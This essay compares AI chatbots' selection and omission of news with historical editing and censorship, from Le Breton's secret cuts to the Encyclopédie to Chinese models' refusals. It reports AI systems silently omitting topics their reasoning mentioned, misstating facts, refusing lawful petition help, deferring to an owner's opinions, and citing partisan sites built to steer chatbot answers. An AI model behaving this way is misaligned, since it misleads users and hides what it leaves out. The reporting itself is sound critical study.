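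xAI was changing several things at once, so this was not a controlled experiment. That same week, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model, which it said had left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. Outsiders could connect the political shift to particular sentences in Grok's prompts only because xAI had begun publishing the prompts in May.

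When users asked Grok 4, released that month, for its view on a contentious issue, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion first, though nobody had told it to. The Decoder notes that its system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions and asked for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then tried to stop this by adding a line to the prompt that asked for "independent analysis".

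More controlled tests also show how readily models follow instructions. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) asked five models about 500 contested historical events. Between 11% and 32% of answers to neutral requests failed to match the factual account, compared with between 81% and 97% when the request asked for the revisionist version. Because these instructions were in the user's request, the user would know to expect a revisionist account, unlike a reader who can't see an operator's instructions in a system prompt. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a slanted prompt made summaries of political material worse in both models tested.

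### The search results

When a summarizer searches the web, the search engine's priorities also affect the summary. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked them about territorial disputes. The models' training and the questions stayed the same, but the answers shifted toward the claims of whichever country had supplied the articles, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. A ranking system that puts one country's outlets at the top, perhaps only because they are free and match the query well, can therefore change a summary without anyone intending to take sides.

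### How this differs from having an editor

Web publishers, raters, the people who write guidelines and prompts, and the engineers who rank search results all shape a model's standard of importance, often without knowing of one another. Many people also shape a newspaper's judgment, but an editor can explain and reverse a particular cut. If a summarizer leaves out the ruling on the ballot, its developer may not know whether the cause was the training texts, the raters or the search results.

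An AI summarizer also has no fixed edition to inspect. Someone who wanted to check in August 2025 what Grok had told people on 7 July could not just ask again, because xAI had changed the prompt since then. Even without such changes, two people may get different answers to the same question, because systems usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Peters and Chin-Yee found that overly broad conclusions were much less common at the lowest temperature than at 0.7, so this apparently technical setting affects how many qualifications remain in a summary. The language of the question also affects the answer, as in the study of Chinese media, and the notes a system keeps about its user can too.

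In one respect, though, a model is easier to examine than an editor. An editor can't put together the same front page thousands of times, with one instruction changed and no memory of the earlier attempts. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents a tool for changing one part of a system, such as its system prompt or its notes about the user, while keeping everything else the same. Hagar ran 3,000 trials on questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, all with fixed search results. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers for each political statement they tested, which is enough to distinguish a consistent lean from chance. These tests are limited because companies often hide the parts of a product that a researcher would want to vary, and a test system may behave differently from the one the public uses.

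Readers can test a summarizer on a smaller scale by asking follow-up questions, which they couldn't do with a printed epitome. Asking a model what it considers important is not very informative, because models' descriptions of their priorities match their summaries poorly. Questions about the source are probably more useful. Karl, the shopkeeper, can paste in the newspaper report and ask for a list of every fact the summary left out.

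## Which sources get in

A chatbot that searches for news selects its sources before it cuts anything from them. Karl, the shopkeeper, can ask which facts a summary left out only because he has the newspaper report to paste in. If he had instead asked a chatbot for the latest on the strike, and its search had missed that newspaper, he might never have heard about the ruling on the ballot, however many follow-up questions he asked.

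How much a tool lets in is separate from whether its makers declare their standard. People easily confuse the two and assume that the makers of a narrow tool have something to hide. A shop with "Catholic Books" over the door is narrow but open about what it sells. A shop whose sign says only "Books" misleads its customers if the owner quietly sends back anything by a Protestant, even if it stocks ten times as many titles.

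### Two bibliographies

Gessner's *Bibliotheca universalis* of 1545, an attempt to catalogue every known book, covered 5,031 authors and about 15,000 works (Crippa and Araujo, 2020, *Order of Knowledge, Selection and Bibliographical Tension in the 16th Century*). He included both learned and unlearned authors because he thought they all deserved to be remembered, and he wrote that he "left the selection and judgment of the books to others."

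He did not quite keep to that. He added warnings about works of poor quality because inexperienced readers might also use the catalogue, and he listed only works in Latin, Greek and Hebrew. A scholar in 1545 would probably have found the language limit natural, but it excluded whatever people wrote in German or Italian for readers without Latin.

Antonio Possevino, a Jesuit from Mantua, published his *Bibliotheca selecta* in 1593 to spread Catholic doctrine and drive out heresy. It told readers which authors to read on each subject, from theology to medicine and poetry. Possevino was open about being selective, as Bisello describes in *Diffusione dei libri e censura*. He announced the selection in his title and explained that he had chosen from the best and most tested books he had been able to consult. Others could add more, he said, as long as the Church permitted or approved them. He advised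 readers to check a book against the Index, the Church's list of forbidden books, as a goldsmith checks gold with a touchstone. The Index condemned Gessner, a Protestant.

As a missionary, Possevino tracked down forbidden books and replaced them with approved ones. When no suitable book on a subject existed, he was ready to write it himself. Church examiners reviewed the *Bibliotheca selecta* before publication, and Pope Clement VIII had the Vatican press print the second edition. Possevino also issued parts of it separately as small, cheap books. One historian thinks these must have totaled more than 20,000 copies. At the end of the century, the Church used his work as a basis for purging the libraries of Italian monasteries.

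Possevino's bibliography was much narrower than Gessner's, but arguably clearer about its selection. Anyone who opened it knew that someone had chosen the books and by whose standard. Gessner also stated his policy, but readers of a "universal" library could more easily forget the books it left out. Knowing the standard was no help to a monk whose library had lost its books, though, because a declared standard is useful mainly to readers who can look elsewhere.

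### A news editor's reject box

Unlike Gessner, who could make his catalogue longer, a newspaper editor has a fixed number of columns and a deadline. In *The "Gatekeeper"* (1964, first published in 1950), White examined how one such editor chose stories. "Mr. Gates", as White called him, was in his mid-forties and had about 25 years' experience. He picked the national and international news for the front page of a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000 in an industrial city in the American Midwest.

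For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates put every agency story he didn't use in a box next to his desk. At one in the morning, after his pages were made up, he went through the box and wrote on each story why he had rejected it, if he could remember. This took him up to two hours a night. Three agencies had sent him about 12,400 column inches of copy that week, and he printed 1,297 of them, about a tenth.

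White's table contains 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories. In 640 cases, the editor had no room for the story or had already filled the space by the time it arrived. In another 172, he was waiting for later news. He judged 423 stories not worth printing, most often because they were dull, badly written or, in his words, "no good". A few of his notes were plainly personal, such as "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides". Stories about the Townsend Plan, an old-age pension proposal he thought little of, had almost no chance.

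Mr. Gates had to leave out some stories for lack of space, but that doesn't explain which ones he chose. All three agencies sent him a statement by Cardinal Samuel Stritch of Chicago, who complained that they were not telling readers where their reports on the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary came from. Mr. Gates rejected it three times. On one version he wrote "No space-pure propaganda", so a note about space could also hide his dislike of a story. The hour also mattered, because a story that would have made the front page at eight in the evening might not get in at eleven.

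When White asked Mr. Gates about his prejudices, he said he had few, "built-in or otherwise", and then named President Truman's economics, daylight saving time, warm beer and a "publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". Yet he gave Cardinal Mindszenty's trial about 20 column inches in a single issue, so his prejudices did not predict every choice. His readers could not allow for these prejudices because they saw neither his list nor the box.

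White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective. Reese and Ballinger (2007), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, object that he overestimated one man's power, since Mr. Gates mainly chose between agency stories that were much the same. They also recount a story White told about working as a copy editor in 1947. He disliked the conservative columnist Westbrook Pegler but tried to edit him objectively. When the managing editor remarked that Pegler's columns had become much shorter, White replied that he had been protecting the paper's Catholic readers from offence. He only later admitted that his own politics had probably played a part. If White could misjudge his own reasons, Mr. Gates's notes are not a complete guide to why Mr. Gates chose the stories he did.

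Two later researchers ranked seven kinds of story by how many the agencies sent Mr. Gates and by how many he chose, and found a rank correlation of 0.64. When another researcher studied the same editor 17 years later, the correlation was 0.80. The agencies therefore seem to have largely settled the mix of subjects before he started, although the correlations could also mean that he and the agencies had the same idea of what makes news.

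Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They visited 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio and gave each two files of 98 stories, from which to pick 21. One file contained equal numbers of seven kinds of story. The other had roughly the same mix as the stories the agencies had sent Mr. Gates. The table gives each kind's share of the stories offered and of the stories picked.

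| Kind of story | Equal file: offered | Equal file: picked | Agency-style file: offered | Agency-style file: picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 14.3% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 14.3% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 14.3% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 14.3% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Political | 14.3% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
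| International | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

The same editors picked more than twice as much political news from one file as from the other. If they had shared the agencies' values, their choices from the equal file should have moved back toward the agencies' usual mix, but they didn't. Whitney and Becker infer that editors treat the proportions of the incoming news as a cue. Perhaps the editors just judged story by story and had few firm preferences among subjects, though that makes it odd that they favoured accidents over politics by two to one in the equal file. Either way, the mix of news that Ohio readers got depended heavily on agency staff whose names never appeared in the paper.

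### What five models cited about the Senate races

An AI summarizer gets its source material from a search engine. Unlike Mr. Gates, it also decides what to ask for. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, followed the whole process during the American midterm elections. Every day from 17 October to election day on 3 November, they asked five AI models the same simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races. They collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race each day.

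The models already differed in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%. GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions and rarely for polls. Grok searched for nearly everything, including how to vote. Nobody in the study had told the models whether voters need to know who is ahead or where the candidates stand.

The models also cited different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news outlets, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a government or campaign site. The news outlet cited most often was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet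 on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

When two models answered the same question on the same day, most pairs shared less than 10% of their sources. This probably exaggerates how differently they inform people. Yahoo republishes other outlets' stories, so two models can read the same text at different web addresses, and even the same model may search differently on two attempts. Still, GPT gave voters a good deal of material from the candidates themselves, while Claude gave them mostly journalism.

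Neither approach is obviously wrong. State election offices are the best authority on how to vote, but they won't report that a candidate has broken a promise. Campaign sites are one-sided, but everyone knows that, much as everyone knew where Possevino stood. Voters have no reason to expect the difference, though. People who buy the New York Times have chosen to read it, but probably few picked Grok because it cites the paper.

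The web is far larger than anything Gessner could list, but each answer draws on only a handful of its pages. Readers learn much less about the selection standard from OpenAI's statement that it ranks results by "multiple factors" than they did from Possevino's title. Citations give users a list of the sources that got in, which Mr. Gates's readers never had, but users still can't see the pages that the model found and didn't use.

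### A remembered preference

Researchers can see how a system works if they build it themselves. Hagar did this for the midterms experiment, which resembles Whitney and Becker's in Ohio. Whitney and Becker changed the mix of stories and watched the editors, while Hagar kept the articles the same and changed one short note about the reader.

Six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered five questions about the elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles, in shuffled order. Three came from publishers that the company AllSides rates as left-leaning, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth made a false claim or promoted a conspiracy theory. Before the question, the model received either no note or one of nine short ones, such as "The user identifies as a Republican" or a note naming a publisher the user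 likes to read. Hagar ran every combination ten times.

Hagar included a note saying that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, to check whether any note at all would change the citations. It had no detectable effect. Notes that named a favourite publisher made that publisher more likely to be among the first three sources cited. The increase was 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and 39 points for right-leaning ones. With a right-leaning favourite, GPT-6 Luna put that publisher among its first three sources in 58% of its answers, up from 8%. OpenAI's other two models did so in 78%, up from 24%.

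The same sentence about the reader affected the models differently. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles with or without it, so it mostly moved the favoured publisher closer to the top. OpenAI's models cited only about three, so it often determined whether that publisher was cited at all.

Hagar scored the political balance of the first three articles cited by subtracting the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the number of articles counted. Scores run from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). Without a note, every model's citations leaned somewhat left, with scores from −0.10 to −0.36. The note about a Republican user raised the average by 0.125, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. The note about a Democrat lowered the score by only 0.035, perhaps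 because the citations already leaned left and had less room to move. That drop could be due to chance. Notes that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, occupations that lean Democratic and Republican respectively in the United States, had no significant effect, so the models didn't seem to infer users' politics from their jobs.

One note described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election. It moved citations to the right about as much as the Republican note did. It also raised the share of answers that cited the misleading article by 6.3 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.0. That average hides very different results:

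| Model | Cited the misleading article, no note | With the distrust note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% |
| OpenAI's three models | 0% | 0% |

Only the change for Opus 5.5 was statistically significant by itself. On these five questions, the note did not lead OpenAI's models to cite the misleading article more often, while Opus 5.5 cited it in more than half of its answers when given the note. A model may cite an article to correct a false claim, so a citation is not necessarily an endorsement. The note also combined distrust with a theory about the election, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the change.

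This seems to be a built-in value rather than the system just doing what the reader wants. A person who tells a chatbot that they enjoy a certain newspaper might be pleased to see it cited, but they did not ask for it to come first in an answer about election fraud, and Hagar's models had no instruction to use the notes that way. The notes about party are even less like a request, since a Republican may well want to know what everyone else is reading.

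Hagar built a deliberately simple system, and commercial products may behave differently. They accumulate many notes about a user, which could dilute the effect of any one note. They can also use those notes to write search queries, as in OpenAI's example of the vegan in San Francisco. That could strengthen a note's effect, because the note might also change which articles the search returns, whereas the experiment used the same ten articles for everyone.

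### Sites that pose as local news

Mr. Gates knew that press agents wanted their material in his paper, and he marked 16 stories "Propaganda". People who want their material in AI answers can publish it on a website that looks like a local newspaper, which a search engine may then find.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited seven chatbots for Politico in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarizes the results. Of 168 answers to election questions, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that posed as local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself.

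In Alaska, for example, the left-leaning group American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a local outlet that reported on both, had to explain that it was not connected to The Alaska Independent. A citation that gives only a site's name would not help a voter tell these sites apart.

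The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24). The chatbots in between often differed by only an answer or two, so their ranking doesn't mean much. NewsGuard's prompts involved twelve partisan sites it had picked in advance, six on each side, so the rate for election questions in general is probably lower. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That is a reason to repeat the audit, though anyone can easily check for the missing labels.

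Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap isn't necessarily evidence of bias in the chatbots. The Ohio editors also picked more of whatever was more common in the file. A system that treats every page alike will still favour whoever publishes the most, and AI has made publishing very cheap.

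National Public Radio found a similar network a month later. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) recounts how reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. The reporters could not find out who ran the sites.

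One person can have the same success. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests, so a check of its sources after the first round would have been out of date by the second.

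These cases fit with the Senate study, in which the news outlets the models used most were large and well known. A general question about a Senate race matches thousands of pages, but few pages match a question about affordability in one House district, and the Beacon may have been among the closest. Specific local questions are therefore probably the ones where a manufactured source is most likely to be used and a voter is least able to notice it.

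Ordinary search engines have the same weakness, and theirs is sometimes worse. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines on false stories spread by foreign governments. The chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as fact, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The two cited state-controlled media at similar rates. On false claims that someone has already exposed, a chatbot may well be safer than a list of links. The Beacon is a harder case, because all its stories about McCann could be true.

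Better selection is possible. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the network that ChatGPT picked up. In NewsGuard's audit, however, Gemini cited partisan sites in 10 of its 24 answers. Any company that tries to keep such sites out will need a rule for what counts as a local newspaper. A crude rule, such as ignoring new sites with only a few stories, would exclude the Kalamazoo Beacon but also every honest newspaper in its first month, and the editors of those papers would have good reason to ask what the rule was.

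## What is left out, and whether readers are told

Readers have trouble noticing what a shortened text omits, because a removed passage usually leaves no gap on the page. An editor who suspects that a chatbot ignores her newspaper has an easier time, since she can run a few searches and complain.

People have several words for such removals, and more than one can apply to the same cut because each describes a different aspect of it. An abridgment shortens a text and presents the result as that text or as a fair account of it. Expurgation removes passages because someone judges them harmful or offensive. In censorship, a government, a church or someone else with power over the author or publisher forces the removal. Silent omission leaves something out without telling readers. A single cut would be all four if a ministry ordered a publisher to drop a love scene from a short school version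 of a novel and the publisher didn't mention it.

It is more useful to ask four questions about a cut:

1. Who decided on it?
2. Did they announce that they were cutting?
3. Did they mark each cut?
4. Can readers recover the original?

When a scholar marks a cut in a quotation with an ellipsis and gives the page number, readers can see who shortened the passage and where, and can look up the rest.

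### Le Breton's secret edits

André Le Breton, the publisher of the *Encyclopédie*, did about as badly as possible. In 1759, after seven volumes had appeared, the Parlement of Paris, a high court, condemned the work, and it lost its royal licence. Malesherbes, the official in charge of the book trade, saved it by keeping the manuscripts of the coming volumes in his own house and letting the printing continue in France under the false address of a bookseller in Neuchâtel. According to *L'éditeur comme censeur* (Chartier, 2011), Le Breton censored the remaining volumes himself because he was anxious not to lose this protection.

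Le Breton waited until Diderot had corrected the proof of each article and marked it "good to print". He, or people working for him, then struck out whatever looked dangerous and sometimes wrote something safer in its place. Diderot had approved the proofs, so he had little reason to check the printed sheets.

Selbst, in *18th Volume*, describes 284 surviving pages of proofs from 46 articles, with about 12,800 words altered, inserted or deleted. Le Breton dropped two entire articles, on Christian sects and on toleration, and a subarticle on scholastic theology. Chartier's longer list of suppressed texts includes some reflections on theology and an article on the Protestant religion, which quoted Rousseau's view that this religion was "reasonable and holy".

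Many of the other changes were small. The article on Pegu, a kingdom in what is now Myanmar, reported that its people believed all men would be saved whatever their religion. Diderot's version added "and they are probably right", and Le Breton cut those words. The printed article on sovereignty still said that the purpose of sovereignty was the happiness of the people, but it no longer said that a ruler who forgot this became a tyrant without legitimate authority. The entry for the verb "to vomit" had illustrated its figurative use with the insults that the Church Fathers vomited at one another, but the printed version changed the Church Fathers to "authors".

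Le Breton also removed an argument and its supporting evidence from the article on Arab philosophy. The article had claimed that religion declines as philosophy advances, and cited the number of communion wafers used in certain Catholic parishes, which had fallen from fifty thousand to ten thousand between 1700 and 1759.

Diderot found out what Le Breton had done when he asked for this article in 1764, while preparing the last volumes. On 12 November he wrote Le Breton a furious letter, accusing him of two years of cowardly deceit and of massacring "the work of twenty honest people". He could not measure the damage, because the manuscripts no longer existed and Le Breton had the proofs. He wrote that it would be fair to ask for the proofs, but that he expected nothing from a man who had abused his trust so badly. His daughter later recalled that he almost abandoned the whole work.

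Diderot's friend Friedrich Grimm described the affair in his newsletter in 1771 and added that he had never heard any of the mistreated authors complain. Chartier suggests that Le Breton may have tampered almost exclusively with articles by Diderot and his main collaborator, Louis de Jaucourt. Otherwise, dozens of writers must have failed to notice changes to their own work or kept quiet about them.

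The proofs surfaced in 1933, when Douglas Gordon, an American book collector, bought a set of the *Encyclopédie* with an extra volume that German booksellers had acquired from the Soviet government. Scholars still disagree about whether the volume contains everything Le Breton altered. Gordon and his co-author Norman Torrey doubted it because the volume had so few pages for such a large work. Selbst thinks it probably does, because the page numbers and column lengths in the printed volumes are mostly regular, and large cuts elsewhere should have disturbed them.

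If Selbst is right, Le Breton altered just over 3% of the roughly 9,000 pages of articles in the last ten volumes. He changed an average of fewer than two words a page across all those pages. Someone who compared 20 random pages with the proofs Diderot had approved would have had a 53% chance of finding no changes. An auditor who tests an AI summarizer on 20 random subjects faces the same odds if it trims its answers on the same share of subjects.

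But changing a small share of an encyclopedia can do a lot of damage when someone picks that share by subject, because people don't look up pages at random. A reader who wanted the case for freedom of conscience lost most of what was there, even though the entries on the rivers of Germany were untouched. Readers also had the fewest other sources on the censored subjects, since those were the ones French publishers had the most to fear from printing.

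Diderot told Le Breton that his cuts had left the work empty and insipid, but they did less damage than Diderot feared. Selbst points to the article on Machiavellianism, which reports Machiavelli's remark that he would rather be in hell with Socrates than in heaven with the dull founders of Christianity. Le Breton deleted only the word "dull", so readers could still see what Machiavelli thought of heaven, and the article's sympathy for him survived.

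### Bans that people could read

Unlike Le Breton, the Catholic Church published its decisions. Its 1564 Index banned everything by 610 authors, particular works by another 69, and 297 anonymous titles, according to Bridwell Library's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*. The Index never included reasons, so a Catholic reader could find out that a book was forbidden but not which passages the Church objected to.

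The Church allowed some books once a censor had corrected them. Censors and owners inked out lines, pasted paper over them or cut out whole leaves. Bridwell Library's *Ecclesiastical Censorship* includes a drastic example. A block of ink showed readers exactly where text was missing and roughly how much, and they could sometimes find the missing words in an uncensored copy from a Protestant country. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian in Oxford, used the Index as a guide to what to buy. But when a printer issued a new edition of a corrected book, the pages no longer showed that anything was missing.

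The Qing dynasty in China told readers about some of the books it left out of an imperial library, but not others. In 1772, the Qianlong emperor ordered officials to search the country for valuable books, and this grew into the *Siku quanshu*, an imperial library copied by hand. Wang (2007) reports in *Badly Wanted, but Not for Reading* that officials collected 13,254 titles and chose 3,461 of them for copying. They recorded another 6,793 in a catalogue of works they had considered but not included, so scholars could at least learn that these existed. They rejected or destroyed about 3,000, mostly for political reasons.

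The emperor had announced some of his criteria in an edict, which asked for classics and works of practical value and excluded exam-cramming books, unimportant genealogies, and libellous or trivial writing. A book owner who read it would probably have expected officials to leave out a bad book rather than burn it.

Historians disagree about whether censorship was the aim. Wang reports that most have called the project a literary inquisition, as L. Carrington Goodrich did in 1935. In the 1980s, R. Kent Guy and Frederick Mote argued that it was mainly a scholarly enterprise, and that the censorship alongside it was largely independent. The project also saved books. Its editors pieced together 522 rare works from excerpts in a 1408 encyclopedia and put 385 of them in the library.

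The dispute matters much less for judging the collection than for judging the emperor. Whatever he intended, scholars could not learn from the collection what the destroyed books had said. The search also made destruction easier, because owners had sent their books to the officials who decided what to keep.

### Two books for young readers

In 1818, Thomas Bowdler, an English physician, published *The Family Shakespeare*. His sister Henrietta had published a smaller edition anonymously in 1807. He promised on the title page to add nothing and to omit only what "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family". People have mocked him ever since, and his name gave us the verb "bowdlerize". But he told buyers that he had cut the text, and anyone who objected could easily buy another edition.

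Bowdler did not mark the individual cuts. His version of *Henry IV, Part 2* leaves out Doll Tearsheet, a prostitute, and a child who had never read the original would not have known which scenes she had been cut from. Readers who see a general announcement of cuts know to be careful, but it doesn't help them much with a particular scene.

In 1967, the American publisher Ballantine released a school edition of Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel about firemen who burn books. The edition had milder language and some changed incidents. For example, a drunk man became a sick one. Ballantine included no notice of the changes, and for some years in the 1970s it sold no other version. In a 1979 afterword, Bradbury wrote that the editors had censored about 75 passages and that he had learned of it from students. Ballantine then restored the text.

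Both editors wanted to protect the young from rude words, and Bowdler probably cut more. The students could notice Ballantine's cuts only because older copies were still around to compare, but Diderot's readers had no uncut text to compare for almost 170 years.

### What Chinese models refuse

AI companies in China work under public rules about what their systems may produce. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the government's Interim Measures of 2023, which require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. A service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to CEIAS, a research institute that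 studies Asia.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, contains more exact instructions. A company must build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China.

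The standard also requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, which include harming the national image. Together, these two requirements give companies a reason to have a model leave out the forbidden parts of a subject rather than refuse to answer. The standard's translators say it is unclear how strictly anyone can enforce its more demanding parts.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Apart from DeepSeek and GPT-4o, all the models dated from 2023.

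For a newer experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests from an imaginary citizen who wants help with a lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. They changed only the names of the cities and the government between versions. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed users in Chinese cities to official channels.

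Refusals also depended on what the citizen wanted to do. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help organizing people and 33% of requests for help expressing an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organize people in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but cracked down on anything that might bring people together.

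American models showed a milder version of the same pattern. The four that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Their makers presumably don't take orders from the Chinese government, so a higher refusal rate for requests that mention China doesn't by itself prove that the government ordered the refusals. These were also requests for help with writing and organizing, and a model that won't draft a petition might still summarize a report about one.

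*InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports results for 19 models, including some of the latest. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on harmless claims but only 18% of those based on claims critical of China, although such claims appear in mainstream Western reporting. For ten of the models, compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

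### Answers with the subject missing

A refusal is annoying, but the user knows that the model has not answered and can ask someone else. If the model gives an answer that avoids the subject, the user is less likely to notice the omission.

Models seem to deflect requests more often when users write in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. But 23% of the answers deflected the request, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would make the models look more forthcoming in Chinese than they are.

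Pan and Xu also found misleading answers. One Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship in China with a statement that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some of the Chinese models' errors may have been ordinary mistakes, since the American models made them too.

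DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so omissions from its answers are easier to see. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. Twelve requests (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank. In another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the Nord Stream pipeline leak.

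A model's written reasoning is loosely comparable to Diderot's proofs, since it records what the model had before it produced the final text. But Diderot had approved his pages for print, while a model's reasoning is rough work, and a good answer may leave much of it out. Counting keywords is also a crude measure, because an answer can discuss a protest without repeating the words in the question. Still, dropping the subject altogether goes beyond tidying the reasoning.

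Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and had it write the answers. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" often appeared in these answers but not in R1's own. The second model may have a different style, so these missing words are weaker evidence than the missing topics.

The table applies the four questions to each case, with an ordinary AI summary added for comparison.

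| Case | Who decided | Announced? | Each cut marked? | Original recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Encyclopédie*, last ten volumes | Publisher, fearing the state | No | No | Not until 1933 |
| Catholic Index and expurgated copies | Church | Yes, without reasons | Often in old copies, not in new editions | Usually, from copies abroad |
| *Siku quanshu* | Emperor and officials | Partly | Listed 6,793 titles, but not the destroyed ones | Often not |
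| *The Family Shakespeare* | The Bowdlers | Yes | No | Easily |
| *Fahrenheit 451*, school edition | Publisher | No | No | Yes, from an older copy |
| Chinese model refuses | State and company | Rules public, test questions not | Yes | From other sources |
| Chinese model avoids the subject | Often unclear | Rules public, test questions not | No | Only if the user suspects something |
| Ordinary AI summary | Often nobody in particular | Users expect shortening | No | Yes, if it links to its sources |

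### Can an outsider tell why something is missing?

An answer may leave out a fact because someone ordered it removed, the model never learned it, or there was no room for it, and the omission looks the same to users in each case.

Researchers disagree about what counts as censorship. Pan and Xu reserve the word for restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, use it for any refusal or omission, deliberate or not, because outsiders often can't establish intent.

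Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from several countries about 2,371 political figures. They counted an omission when a model left out a crime or achievement that at least 80% of the models' answers mentioned. GPT-4o, for example, left out such a crime for 9% of the relevant figures from developed countries outside the United States. Because the standard is what the majority mentioned, and most of the models were Western, the method may exaggerate omissions by the non-Western models.

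It also can't distinguish deliberate suppression from omissions made to keep an answer short. Claude, the Russian YandexGPT and the Chinese Wenxiaoyan had some of the highest omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers on average. A user can check by asking a follow-up question. If a model leaves a war crime out of a short biography but describes it when asked, it probably ranked the crime too low to include in the space available. If it refuses to discuss the crime at all, lack of space can't be the reason.

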